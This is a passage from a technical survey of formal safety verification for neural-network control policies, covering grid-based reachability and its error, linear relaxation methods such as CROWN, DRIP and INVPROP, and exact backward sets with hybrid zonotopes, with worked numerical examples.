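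Computing time grows faster than memory as the grid becomes finer, because smaller cells also require shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in four dimensions means 16 times as many points and twice as many steps, or 32 times the work. Weekly and Bayen's timings for a four-dimensional pursuit problem are close to this rule. Going from 31 to 51 points per dimension should increase computing time by a factor of about 12, and their solver's time rose from 16 to 222 milliseconds, a factor of 13.5.

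In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues called grid computations in four and five dimensions slow but feasible. Lin and Bansal in 2023 and Singh and colleagues in 2024 still put the practical limit at five dimensions, although the computations have become much faster. Weekly and Bayen solve a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per dimension in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, but they write that they "only move the constants" and still regard four dimensions as the limit for real-time use. For larger systems, many researchers instead train a neural network to approximate V, which weakens the guarantee.

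### Splitting a system into smaller ones

Some larger systems separate into parts that fit on smaller grids. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, divide the state into z₁, z₂ and a shared part zₛ, and require dynamics of the form

ż₁ = f₁(z₁, zₛ, u)

ż₂ = f₂(z₂, zₛ, u)

żₛ = fₛ(zₛ, u).

System decomposition can replace one large grid with smaller ones that share variables. The simplest example is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its x-position and y-position both depend on its heading but not on each other, so two grids of 10,000 points, one for x and heading and one for y and heading, can replace a grid of a million. If six variables split into two overlapping groups of four, the memory falls from 8 TB to 1.6 GB. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via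 System Decomposition* (2016) applied the method to a six-dimensional quadrotor model that had been too large for standard grids, and Chen and colleagues extended it to a ten-dimensional one.

Whether smaller unavoidable sets can be combined without error depends on the shape of the unsafe set. A square obstacle is the intersection of a range of x and a range of y. Every control puts the car in both ranges at the final time exactly when every control puts it in the x-range and every control puts it in the y-range, so intersecting the two smaller unavoidable sets gives the right answer. If the unsafe set is instead the union of the two ranges, every control might put the car in one range or the other even though the car could avoid either range alone. Combining the smaller sets would then miss dangerous states.

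Decomposition over a whole time interval needs further conditions, because intersecting the smaller tubes can count a collision where there is none. The car might cross the x-range after three seconds and the y-range after seven without ever being in both at once. Chen and colleagues prove conditions under which tubes decompose. With disturbances, their method gives slightly conservative sets.

A learned policy usually breaks the required structure. If a steering network takes both coordinates as inputs, u = π(z₁, z₂, zₛ), the heading depends on both x and y, and neither subsystem can evolve without the other. Decomposition is therefore much more useful for computing unavoidable sets and safety filters than for testing a network. Bansal and colleagues describe a fallback that treats the missing variables as disturbances, so the x-subsystem would have to allow for every possible y. The result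 is still an over-approximation, but it can be very large if the steering depends strongly on y.

### How exact a grid solution is

Papers on this method often use "exact" to describe the solution of the equation, not its approximation on a grid. When Chen and colleagues call a decomposition exact, they mean that it adds no error beyond that of the smaller grids. Singh and colleagues treat a solution on a 201 × 201 grid as the ground truth for judging learned value functions. For certification, it matters more which side of the true boundary the computed one falls on. Mitchell and colleagues write that their scheme aims for accuracy, not over-approximation, and that "the error may be of either sign".

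The robot on a line shows how numerical error can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a basic solver takes steps of 0.1 seconds and assumes that V changes at a constant rate during each step. Left of x = 1, every step multiplies the slope of V by 1.1, but the true factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 30 steps the slope is 17.4 instead of 20.1, which puts the boundary at 0.943 instead of 0.950. A robot that starts at 0.945 passes the test but enters the unsafe set after 2.9 seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds the gap is ten times smaller, but the solver still labels some unsafe states as safe.

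Measured errors are often small. For two aircraft on a collision course, Mitchell and colleagues compared a computed set with about 240,000 points known to lie on the true boundary. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was below 3 per cent of a cell. They also applied such sets to about 1,600 cases from Californian air traffic records and detected every potential conflict, with three false alarms.

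When the true set is unknown, researchers can only compare one computation with another. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) computed the same set in two ways and found that the boundaries came closer together as the grid grew from 50 to 300 points per dimension, until they differed by at most 0.0017, less than the grid spacing. This agreement is reassuring, but both boundaries could still be off in the same direction.

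Two solvers that use accepted methods can also disagree. On the four-dimensional pursuit problem, Weekly and Bayen's set was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than that of a standard reference program on the same grid. The programs extended V differently beyond the edge of the grid and used different amounts of smoothing. Once Weekly and Bayen matched these two choices, the sets agreed to within 0.6 per cent. Rounding mattered much less, since switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers changed at most 0.1 per cent of the set. Neither program comes with a proof that its set contains the true one.

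*Contract2Reach* (2026) relies on a classic theorem by Barles and Souganidis, under which a scheme converges to the viscosity solution as the grid is refined if it is consistent with the equation, stable and monotone. A scheme is monotone if raising a value on the current grid never lowers a value at the next step. This theorem gives no rate of convergence, but an older one by Crandall and Lions bounds the error of monotone schemes by a multiple of √Δt. Halving that bound requires four times as many time steps and four times as many grid points in each dimension, which in four dimensions is 1,024 times the work. The popular fifth-order WENO scheme is not monotone, so neither theorem covers it, and confidence in it comes mainly from tests like those above.

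### Making the result an enclosure

A proven error bound would be enough, because if the computed value V̂ differs from V by at most E at every state, the set where V̂ ≤ E contains every state where V ≤ 0. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses such a bound to declare a state safe if V̂ is above E, unsafe if V̂ is below −E, and undetermined in between. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability because it estimates V by random sampling. A grid solver would need an E proved for the system at hand, not an error measured on a different problem. A safety filter needs the same bound, since it can react too late if its margin m is smaller than E.

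Some grid methods come from viability theory, which studies the states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. According to a slide by Mitchell, these methods guarantee an over-approximation. But *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) cites a result that, for discrete-time systems, the computed set may neither contain the true set nor lie inside it, and may count unsafe states as safe. The guarantee therefore has to come from the specific algorithm.

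Tabbara and colleagues build the error bound into the calculation itself. Their method works in discrete time and assigns values to whole cells instead of points. Suppose a cell s has centre c and half-width r, and that l and the one-step map f have Lipschitz constants Lₗ and L_f. Then l is at least l(c) − Lₗr everywhere in the cell, and every successor of the cell lies within L_f·r of f(c). For a system without a free control, a lower bound V₋ on the true value follows from repeating

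V₋(s) = min{ l(c) − Lₗr, lowest V₋ among the cells that the successors may touch }.

When the control is free, the method chooses the best action at each step. The cells with V₋ ≤ 0 contain the true backward set however coarse the grid is.

The two methods differ, for example, when a post 0.6 m wide stands midway between two grid points 1 m apart. Each point is 0.5 m from the centre of the post, so l = 0.2 m at both, and a solver that interpolates between them misses the post. The cell method subtracts the cell's half-width of 0.5 m from l, which gives −0.3 m, and marks both cells as possibly unsafe.

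A closed loop with a fixed policy has no free control input, so this method can test a learned policy if the analyst can bound the Lipschitz constant of x → f(x, π(x)). For a ReLU network, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant of π, but it is usually very loose. The grid cells must then be tiny for the enclosure to be useful.

Tabbara and colleagues also compute an upper bound, which identifies states that are certainly unsafe, and keep splitting the cells that neither bound settles. They tested whether systems could reach a goal without entering an unsafe region:

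| System | State variables | Share of states settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, no control | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Vehicle with controlled acceleration in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

On the five-dimensional model, the program ran out of its 18 GB of memory at the next refinement. In a separate test of avoidance alone, with a car that can only steer, about 17 per cent of the 1.7 million cells in a uniform grid remained unsettled. Tabbara and colleagues simulated one random start from each of the 973,616 cells certified as safe, and every run stayed within its bound for 1,000 steps.

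These certificates cover the system only at the sampling times, which in most of the tests were 0.3 seconds apart, and only for a finite list of actions. In the experiments, Tabbara and colleagues also computed each step by numerical integration, which has a small error. They note that validated solvers can bound this error and leave the extension to continuous time for future work.

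## Polytope enclosures from linear relaxation of the policy

Grid-based methods run out of memory beyond about five state variables, and the number of polytopes needed for an exact analysis of a ReLU policy can grow with every step. Linear relaxation avoids both problems but produces some false alarms. It bounds the network's output between two affine functions, so that linear programs can find a simple set that contains the backprojection set. Researchers developed most of these algorithms in 2022 and 2023.

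### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a and b. If b ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if a ≥ 0, it always equals z, so nothing needs relaxing. If a < 0 < b, the kink at zero lies inside the interval, and researchers call the neuron unstable. The ReLU is convex, so between a and b its graph lies on or below the straight line from (a, 0) to (b, b):

ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

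For the lower bound, any line through the origin with a slope α from 0 to 1 will do:

αz ≤ ReLU(z).

This holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The gap between the two lines is α|a| at the left end and (1 − α)b at the right end, so the area between them is

½(b − a)(α|a| + (1 − α)b).

The area is smallest with α = 1 if |a| < b, and with α = 0 if |a| > b.

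CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, combines such lines into bounds for a whole network. It starts with an expression for the output and replaces one layer after another until the expression depends only on the input. "Backward" here means backward through the network's layers, not through time. For a lower bound on the output, CROWN uses the lower line of every neuron with a positive weight and the upper line of every neuron with a negative weight.

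Take the policy π(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. For x between −1 and 2, the lower line of the first ReLU is x and the upper line of the second is (x + 1)/3, so

π(x) ≥ x − (x + 1)/3 = (2x − 1)/3.

The upper bound uses the upper line of the first ReLU, (2/3)(x + 1), and the lower line of the second, 0, which gives π(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). At x = 2 the true output is 1, but the upper bound is 2, because the calculation bounds the two neurons separately and ignores that both depend on the same x.

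In a deeper network, CROWN also needs a and b for every hidden neuron, which it finds by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron. If the input region is a box, the signs of an affine function's coefficients determine the corners where it takes its extreme values, so the whole calculation works without a solver.

### One step back

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, built an algorithm called BReach-LP on these bounds. It handles linear dynamics x′ = Mx + Bu + c, where u is the action. One step back works as follows:

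1. Use the action limits alone to find a box R around the backreachable set. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest.
2. Run CROWN on the policy over R. This gives affine functions π_L and π_U with π_L(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ π_U(x) for every x in R.
3. For each state variable, solve two more linear programs for its smallest and largest value, now with the constraints that x lies in R, that π_L(x) ≤ u ≤ π_U(x), and that Mx + Bu + c lies in the target.

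The resulting box contains the backprojection set. If the policy takes a state x into the target, then x lies in R because π(x) is an allowed action. The pair (x, π(x)) also satisfies every constraint in item 3, so x lies in the final box. This argument fails if the network can output an action beyond the limits used in item 1. Clipping each action to its limits prevents this and adds only two ReLUs per action.

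A system with one state variable shows where the false alarms come from. Let the policy be π(x) = ReLU(x), so that

x′ = x + ReLU(x),

with a target from 1 to 2 and allowed actions from 0 to 2. Negative states stay where they are and positive states double, so the true backprojection set is [0.5, 1].

Some allowed action leads from x into the target whenever x lies between −1 and 2, so R = [−1, 2]. On this interval |a| = 1 is smaller than b = 2, and the tighter lower line has slope 1:

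x ≤ u ≤ (2/3)(x + 1).

At the smallest state that passes, the largest possible action just reaches the target, so x + (2/3)(x + 1) = 1 and x = 0.2. At the largest, the smallest possible action just avoids overshooting, so 2x = 2 and x = 1. The enclosure is therefore [0.2, 1], and the states from 0.2 to 0.5 are false alarms. From x = 0.2, the policy moves the system to 0.4, but the relaxation also permits an action of 0.8, which would take it to 1. If the lower bound had slope 0 instead of 1, the enclosure would be [0.2, 2].

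### Relaxing again over a smaller region

Most of that error comes from relaxing the policy over [−1, 2], which includes many states that don't lead into the target. Since [0.2, 1] contains every state that does, the analyst can run CROWN again over that interval alone. The ReLU's input is always positive there, so both bounds equal x. The target condition becomes 1 ≤ 2x ≤ 2, and the new enclosure is exactly [0.5, 1].

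*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) repeats this relaxation. Each pass relaxes the closed loop over the enclosure from the previous pass, so the enclosures can only shrink. Each one is valid, so the analyst can stop after any pass. More passes help when the action limits are wide. If the example allowed actions up to 10, the backreachable set would be [−9, 2]. With slope 1 throughout, the successive enclosures would be about [−0.54, 1], [0.39, 1] and finally [0.5, 1].

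DRIP also replaces boxes with general polytopes. In a system with position and velocity, a fast state far from an obstacle and a slow state close to it can lead to the same collision. The backprojection set is then a slanted strip that fills little of its bounding box. Suppose the target is {y : Hy ≤ h}. DRIP runs CROWN on the whole closed loop and obtains a lower bound on each row of Hx′:

Gx + g ≤ Hx′ for every x in the current region.

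If x′ lies in the target, then Hx′ ≤ h, so x must satisfy Gx ≤ h − g. DRIP adds these half-spaces to the current enclosure. Their slopes follow the faces of the target, so nobody has to choose directions. For the scalar example, the two rows give 2x ≤ 2 and −(5/3)x − 2/3 ≤ −1, which are the earlier bounds x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.2.

On later passes, DRIP relaxes the network over the polytope itself. It writes each point as a weighted average of the polytope's vertices, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A linear function of these weights is smallest when all the weight is on its smallest coefficient, so this step needs no solver either. But DRIP must list the vertices, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A variant called DRIP-HPoly avoids the list by relaxing over the polytope's bounding box.

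The number of faces can also grow quickly, because each pass may add as many faces as the target has, and the enclosure from one step is the target for the next. With two state variables, a rectangular target and five passes per step, the enclosure can have up to 24 faces after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler outer bound if it has too many faces, but they did not need to in their experiments. On a two-variable model of position and velocity, DRIP cut the error of an earlier method 371-fold at a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds.

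They also certified a simulated ground robot whose policy had two layers of ten neurons. After 15 passes, the one-step enclosure lay inside the obstacle, so the stopping test certified the robot for all future steps.

### Choosing where to cut

Dividing the region into pieces and relaxing the policy over each separately also tightens the bounds. In the scalar example, one cut at the midpoint of [−1, 2] is enough. On the left piece, the upper line is (x + 1)/3, and only the endpoint x = 0.5 can reach the target. On the right piece, the relaxation is exact and gives [0.5, 1].

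Even cuts become expensive as the number of state variables grows, since five pieces per variable make 25 boxes in two dimensions and 15,625 in six. In a longer follow-up to BReach-LP, Rober and colleagues introduced guided partitioning, which cuts only where the result can improve. It is part of their algorithm HyBReach-LP, which can also use the constraints of several steps at once. The procedure is:

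1. Draw random states from R, simulate one trajectory from each, and put a box Q around those that reach the target.
2. Take the piece that extends farthest from Q. If it contains sampled states that reach the target, cut it so that they all end up on one side. Otherwise cut it in half.
3. Stop cutting a piece if no state in it satisfies the relaxed constraints, or if it has become very small.
4. Repeat until the piece farthest from Q needs no more cutting or the number of pieces reaches a chosen limit.

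The final enclosure is a box containing every sampled state that reaches the target, so it must also contain Q, and cuts inside Q cannot make it smaller. The random samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can make the enclosure looser, but it will still contain the backprojection set. On the two-variable model, guided cuts took about 2 seconds to reach the smallest error possible with boxes, while a uniform 12 × 12 partition had not reached it after 5 seconds.

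The larger test was a quadrotor with six state variables, flying toward an obstacle under a policy with two layers of 20 neurons. Rober and colleagues computed enclosures for six steps of one second. None of them intersected the initial states, so the flight was safe in the model. They then measured how much each improvement contributed to the runtime:

| Method | Pieces | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
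| Uniform cuts | 15,625 | 3,796 s |
| Uniform cuts, faster set-up of the linear programs | 15,625 | 2,064 s |
| The same, skipping programs that cannot enlarge the box | 15,625 | 1,365 s |
| Guided cuts with both speed-ups | 750 | 28 s |

The total speed-up is about 136-fold. Guided partitioning accounts for a factor of 49, and the two changes to the linear programs account for the remaining factor of 2.8. The uniform partition in this comparison was the coarsest one that could certify the flight.

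The quadrotor test is less demanding than its six dimensions and six steps suggest. The model is linear and treats the three axes as separate pairs of position and velocity, with no tilting or rotor dynamics. The calculation could have stopped after one step, so the experiment shows little about how error builds up over time. The unsafe set is a box in all six variables and includes only velocities between −1 and 1 along each axis, so flying through the obstacle at a speed of 2 would not count as a collision.

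### Using the target to tighten the hidden layers

BReach-LP computes the ranges of the hidden neurons from the input region alone. In backward analysis, this region is often large, so many neurons appear unstable even though they are always on, or always off, for the states that reach the target. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that uses the target to narrow these ranges.

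It does so with a Lagrange multiplier, which moves a constraint into the quantity to be minimized. In the scalar example, let f(x) = x + ReLU(x). To find the smallest x with f(x) ≥ 1, choose any γ ≥ 0 and minimize

x + γ(1 − f(x))

over the whole region [−1, 2]. At every state that satisfies the constraint, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum is never larger than the smallest x with f(x) ≥ 1. CROWN's upper bound on f is (5/3)x + 2/3. Substituting it gives the lower bound

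x(1 − 5γ/3) + γ/3.

With γ = 0, this is smallest at x = −1, so the bound has not improved. With γ = 3/5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.2, matching the linear program's bound. INVPROP looks for a good γ by gradient ascent on a GPU. If it stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

The same calculation works for the input of any hidden neuron. INVPROP bounds each neuron over the states that reach the target, uses the narrower ranges to relax the network again, and repeats. It refines every layer this way, while DRIP refines only the region of states. A tighter range in one layer can improve the layers on both sides of it, so INVPROP has to sweep through the network several times, and its computation grows with the square of the network's depth.

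INVPROP describes the preimage by half-spaces in directions the user chooses, such as 40 evenly spaced directions in a plane. For a closed loop with linear dynamics, Kotha and colleagues combine the dynamics and policy into one ReLU network and stack a copy for each step, so ten steps become a 21-layer network.

They also ran INVPROP on the six-variable quadrotor and compared the volumes of the one-step enclosures in the three position variables. The obstacle has a volume of 8. An earlier refinement of BReach-LP gave a box of volume 64 in 12 seconds without cuts, and using 15,625 pieces reduced the volume to 0.064 but took 662 seconds. INVPROP gave a volume of 0.0000249 in 214 seconds without cuts. By these figures, its box is about 2,570 times smaller than the 15,625-piece result, although the paper's text puts the factor at 257. The comparison does not include guided partitioning, which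 had certified a flight past this obstacle in 28 seconds on a different computer. Once the enclosure lies inside the obstacle, shrinking it further does not change the safety verdict.

The networks in these control experiments are tiny compared with those verified without a feedback loop. In the same paper, Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to help verify that small image changes do not affect an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The standard verifier solved 48 of 116 difficult cases, and adding INVPROP solved six more.

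### Backward sets in several parts

A single polytope cannot exactly represent some backprojection sets, however tight the bounds are. With the policy π(x) = 2·ReLU(−x), the system x′ = x + π(x) moves to |x|, so the backprojection set of [1, 2] has two separate parts, [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. Any convex set that contains both parts also contains the states between them, which do not reach [1, 2] in one step, and repeating the relaxation cannot remove them. Splitting the state space at zero helps only if the method keeps the two results separate, but HyBReach-LP encloses them in one box.

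*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage with a union of non-overlapping polytopes. In each piece of the input region, affine upper bounds on the target conditions give a polytope that contains the preimage, and affine lower bounds give one that lies inside it. The method then splits the piece where the gap between the polytope and the true preimage looks largest, based on random samples. Within each piece, it adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to shrink an outer polytope or enlarge an inner one. As in guided partitioning, the guarantee does not depend on the samples.

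PREMAP can split the input region along an input variable or along the switching boundary of a ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that input splits work well for controllers with few state variables, while image networks with hundreds of inputs need ReLU splits. For nine small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and returned 131 polytopes. PREMAP took about 1 second to find an outer approximation, which on average used one polytope and overestimated the volume by 4 per cent.

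They also compared PREMAP with a later version of INVPROP that cuts the region as well, using controllers for three standard reinforcement-learning tasks. A volume of 1.00 would match the true set:

| Controller | Method | Polytopes | Relative volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 2 × 64 neurons | INVPROP | 196 | 1.12 | 225 s |
| | PREMAP | 8 | 1.24 | 6 s |
| Lunar lander, 2 × 64 neurons | INVPROP | 221 | 1.38 | 358 s |
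| | PREMAP | 90 | 1.25 | 50 s |
| Dubins rejoin, 2 × 256 neurons | INVPROP | 205 | 1.88 | 361 s |
| | PREMAP | 13 | 1.23 | 9 s |

PREMAP is fast partly because it stops once the relative volume falls below a threshold, here 1.25. On cart-pole, INVPROP took much longer but produced a tighter set. On a simpler parking task with two inputs, INVPROP was slightly faster and produced a slightly tighter set.

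These controller tests compute the states in which the network selects a given action, such as pushing the cart to one side. They cover a single pass through the network and don't include the dynamics, so they do not show which states lead to a crash. For linear dynamics, the stacked network of Kotha and colleagues would turn PREMAP's output into backprojection sets, but the number of polytopes could grow with every step.

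### Nonlinear dynamics

Linear programs cannot represent a term like v cos θ, the forward motion of a robot with speed v and heading θ. For systems with such terms, Rober and colleagues developed BReach-MILP, which solves mixed-integer linear programs.

It uses an earlier method, OVERT, to enclose the dynamics. OVERT rewrites the dynamics as a combination of affine functions and nonlinear functions of one variable, then encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. It must first rewrite any product of two variables, for example as pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, which contains only squares of single quantities. The user sets an error tolerance, and a smaller tolerance produces more line segments and a harder optimization problem.

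The ReLU network needs no relaxation in this version. For a ReLU with input z between a and b and output y, the program adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ bδ, y ≤ z − a(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 these conditions force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, they would allow every y from ReLU(z) up to b(z − a)/(b − a), the upper line from the start of this section. Restricting δ to 0 or 1 therefore removes the relaxation error, but the solver may have to search through the on/off combinations of all the unstable neurons.

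One step of BReach-MILP follows the same plan as BReach-LP. It encloses the dynamics over the whole operating region and uses the action limits to find a box around the backreachable set. It then encloses the dynamics again over this smaller box, adds an exact encoding of the network, and finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. The remaining error comes from the enclosure of the dynamics and the box shape of the result. BReach-MILP requires piecewise-linear activation functions, while BReach-LP can also handle smooth ones such as tanh.

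Rober and colleagues tested it on a ground robot with dynamics

pₓ′ = pₓ + v cos θ

p_y′ = p_y + v sin θ.

The policy, a network with three layers of ten neurons, chose v and θ to steer the robot from the left past an obstacle at the origin. None of the nine backward enclosures touched the initial states, so the robot was safe in the model over that horizon. Unexpectedly, the enclosures moved further to the right with every step, into an area where the robot should already have been driving away from the obstacle. For a similar robot with linear dynamics, they had stayed close to the obstacle.

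The cause was that the policy represented the heading as a number from 0 to 2π, where both ends mean "right". To the right of the obstacle, the training data contained headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through every value in between, including π, which means "left". In a narrow strip along the axis, the policy therefore turned the robot around and drove it into the obstacle. Simulations from sampled states in the first backward enclosure confirmed the collisions.

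The certificate was still correct because the robot started on the other side. If the designers had represented headings from −π to π, the jump would have occurred to the left of the obstacle, and the dangerous strip would have run through the initial states. Test drives from the planned starting area would not have revealed the fault, and random tests elsewhere could easily have missed such a narrow strip. The backward sets revealed it because they are calculated starting from the obstacle, regardless of where the robot is supposed to be.

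### Relaxations from 2025 and 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks, and instead extend CROWN-style bounds to nonlinear dynamics with several variables. Their method starts with upper and lower values at the points of a grid, chosen so that the surfaces between them enclose the function. It then shifts an affine function of any chosen slope until it lies above all the upper values, and another until it lies below all the lower ones.

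For the function x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4, and valid lower values are −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75. A slope of 2 gives

2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x.

Splitting the interval at 1 and choosing new slopes reduces the gap from 1.25 to 0.25 on both halves. The resulting program, CLIPPER, links the relaxed dynamics and the network over all time steps in one graph. It repeatedly splits either a range of states or a neuron, and computes bounds for many cases in parallel on graphics cards. Because the bounds cover the entire graph, they keep some of the dependence between steps that a separate box at each step would lose.

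CLIPPER runs forward from the initial states. Because every node in its graph has affine bounds, the multiplier in INVPROP could in principle add a target constraint, which would give a backward method that handles nonlinear dynamics without integer variables.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) applies the same family of bounds to a network that models part of the dynamics. It aims to find the states from which some choice of actions can keep the system within its limits forever, so the result does not certify any particular policy.

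Other recent work concerns the network alone. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) builds on PREMAP's procedure of cutting and bounding. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) argue that provable methods will always scale poorly because computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem such as 3-SAT. They use randomized decision trees to propose regions of inputs, then test them with further samples. This gives a statistical guarantee about how much of each region has the desired property and how much of the preimage the regions cover. It does not provide the over-approximation that an avoidance certificate needs.

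INVPROP went backward through a closed loop with a fixed policy in 2023, and the FABRIC algorithms of 2026 do so for nonlinear dynamics.

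## Zonotope enclosures and exact hybrid zonotopes

When a backward set has several parts, the convex enclosures of the previous section fill in the space between them, and most also contain error from relaxing the policy. Hybrid zonotopes avoid both problems for a ReLU policy with linear dynamics. They extend an older kind of set, the zonotope, which has the form

Z = { c + Gξ : |ξᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i }.

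The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are the generators, and the numbers ξᵢ are the factors. In the plane, two generators span a parallelogram and three usually span a hexagon.

A linear map M turns this zonotope into one with centre Mc and generators MG. The sum of two zonotopes, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, has centre c₁ + c₂ and the generators of both. Both operations are exact and require neither a solver nor a list of vertices. A zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions can have 524,288 vertices, but its centre and generators take only 210 numbers to store.

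Backward analysis also has to intersect sets to pick out the states that lead into the target. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and an intersection can destroy that symmetry. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, they form a square, and the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts off one corner and leaves a pentagon, which is not a zonotope.

### Adding equations and switches

A constrained zonotope adds linear equations Aξ = b on the factors. For the pentagon, let x₁ = ξ₁ and x₂ = ξ₂, and add a third factor that appears only in the equation

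ξ₁ + ξ₂ = −0.5 + 1.5ξ₃.

Since ξ₃ is at most 1, the sum cannot exceed 1. Constrained zonotopes can describe any polytope, and intersecting two of them takes no computation beyond writing down more equations. The analyst keeps the factors of both sets and requires that they describe the same point:

c₁ + G₁ξ₁ = c₂ + G₂ξ₂.

A hybrid zonotope also has binary factors, which must be exactly −1 or 1. The two-part set [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] from the previous section becomes

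{ 1.5β + 0.5ξ : β = −1 or 1, |ξ| ≤ 1 }.

A hybrid zonotope with p binary factors is a union of up to 2ᵖ constrained zonotopes, stored in one set of matrices. *zonoLAB* (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023) is a MATLAB toolbox for working with such sets.

### From one ReLU to a whole network

The graph of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the graph of a ReLU with input z between −a and a as the intersection of a parallelogram with the union of two shifted copies of it. Their description simplifies to four equations with one binary factor β:

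z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂)

y = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁)

ξ₁ − ξ₃ = β − 1

ξ₂ − ξ₄ = β + 1.

The two values of β give the two branches of the ReLU. If β = 1, the last equation can hold only with ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₄ = −1, so z and y both equal (a/2)(1 + ξ₁), which ranges from 0 to a. If β = −1, the third equation forces ξ₁ = −1, so y = 0 and z ranges from −a to 0.

To represent a whole network, the analyst writes one such set for each neuron and adds an equation that sets the neuron's input to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. For N neurons, Ortiz and colleagues use 4N continuous factors, N binary factors and 3N equations. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) independently developed a similar construction in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*. It uses 6N continuous factors, N binary factors and 5N equations, plus any needed to describe the operating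 region.

This linear growth improved on *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022), which split the set in two at each neuron and then merged the halves. In the worst case, that method needed about 2ᴺ − 1 binary factors for N neurons, so a network with 15 neurons could need 32,767 instead of 15.

The constant a has to be large enough to cover every input a neuron can receive. If a neuron's input can reach 12 but a = 10, the description leaves out the states that produce inputs above 10, and the certificate could miss a collision.

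### The exact backward set

Zhang, Zhang and Xu consider linear dynamics x′ = Mx + Bu without disturbances. They obtain the one-step backward set as follows:

1. Describe the policy's graph over the operating region, that is, all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x), as a hybrid zonotope.
2. Describe the target as a hybrid zonotope with its own factors.
3. Add one equation per state variable, which together require Mx + Bu to be a point of the target.
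4. Keep the rows that describe x and drop those that describe u.

A pair (x, u) satisfies all the equations exactly when the policy chooses u at x and the dynamics lead into the target. The matrices of the new set are blocks of the old ones, so this step requires no solver or matrix inversion.

The scalar system x′ = x + ReLU(x) with target [1, 2] shows how this works. With a = 2, the state is x = ξ₁ + ξ₂, the action is u = 1 + ξ₁, and the target condition is

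1 + 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 1.5 + 0.5ξ₅.

For β = −1, ξ₁ is −1 and ξ₂ would have to be at least 2, which is impossible. For β = 1, ξ₂ is 1 and the equation gives x = 0.75 + 0.25ξ₅, the interval [0.5, 1]. This is the true backward set, while the first linear relaxation of the same system gave [0.2, 1]. For the earlier system that moves from x to |x|, both values of β are possible, and one formula describes both parts of the set.

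The construction remains exact when the action is limited, because it handles the ReLUs that clip the action like any others. It could also easily include a disturbance that is added to the next state and drawn from a zonotope W. Some disturbance in W takes x into the target exactly when Mx + Bu lies in the sum of the target and −W, and taking this sum only adds generators.

### A safety test without false alarms

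Repeating this calculation with each new set as the target gives P₁ to P_T. To check that none of them meets the initial set I, Zhang, Zhang and Xu solve one mixed-integer linear program per step. Each program looks for factors of Pₜ and I that describe the same state, keeps the binary factors at −1 or 1, and temporarily lets the continuous factors take any value. The system avoids the unsafe set at steps 1 to T if and only if, for every t in that range,

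min { largest |ξᵢ| among the continuous factors } > 1.

A minimum above 1 means that no shared state satisfies the limits on the factors. If the minimum is 1 or less, the solution contains an initial state from which the modeled system actually enters the unsafe set after t steps.

The "if and only if" assumes that the system stays in the operating region, and the analyst has to check separately that no initial state is already unsafe. Solvers such as Gurobi, which Zhang, Zhang and Xu used, also work with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny constraint violations, so a very close result should be checked again.

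### Two small examples

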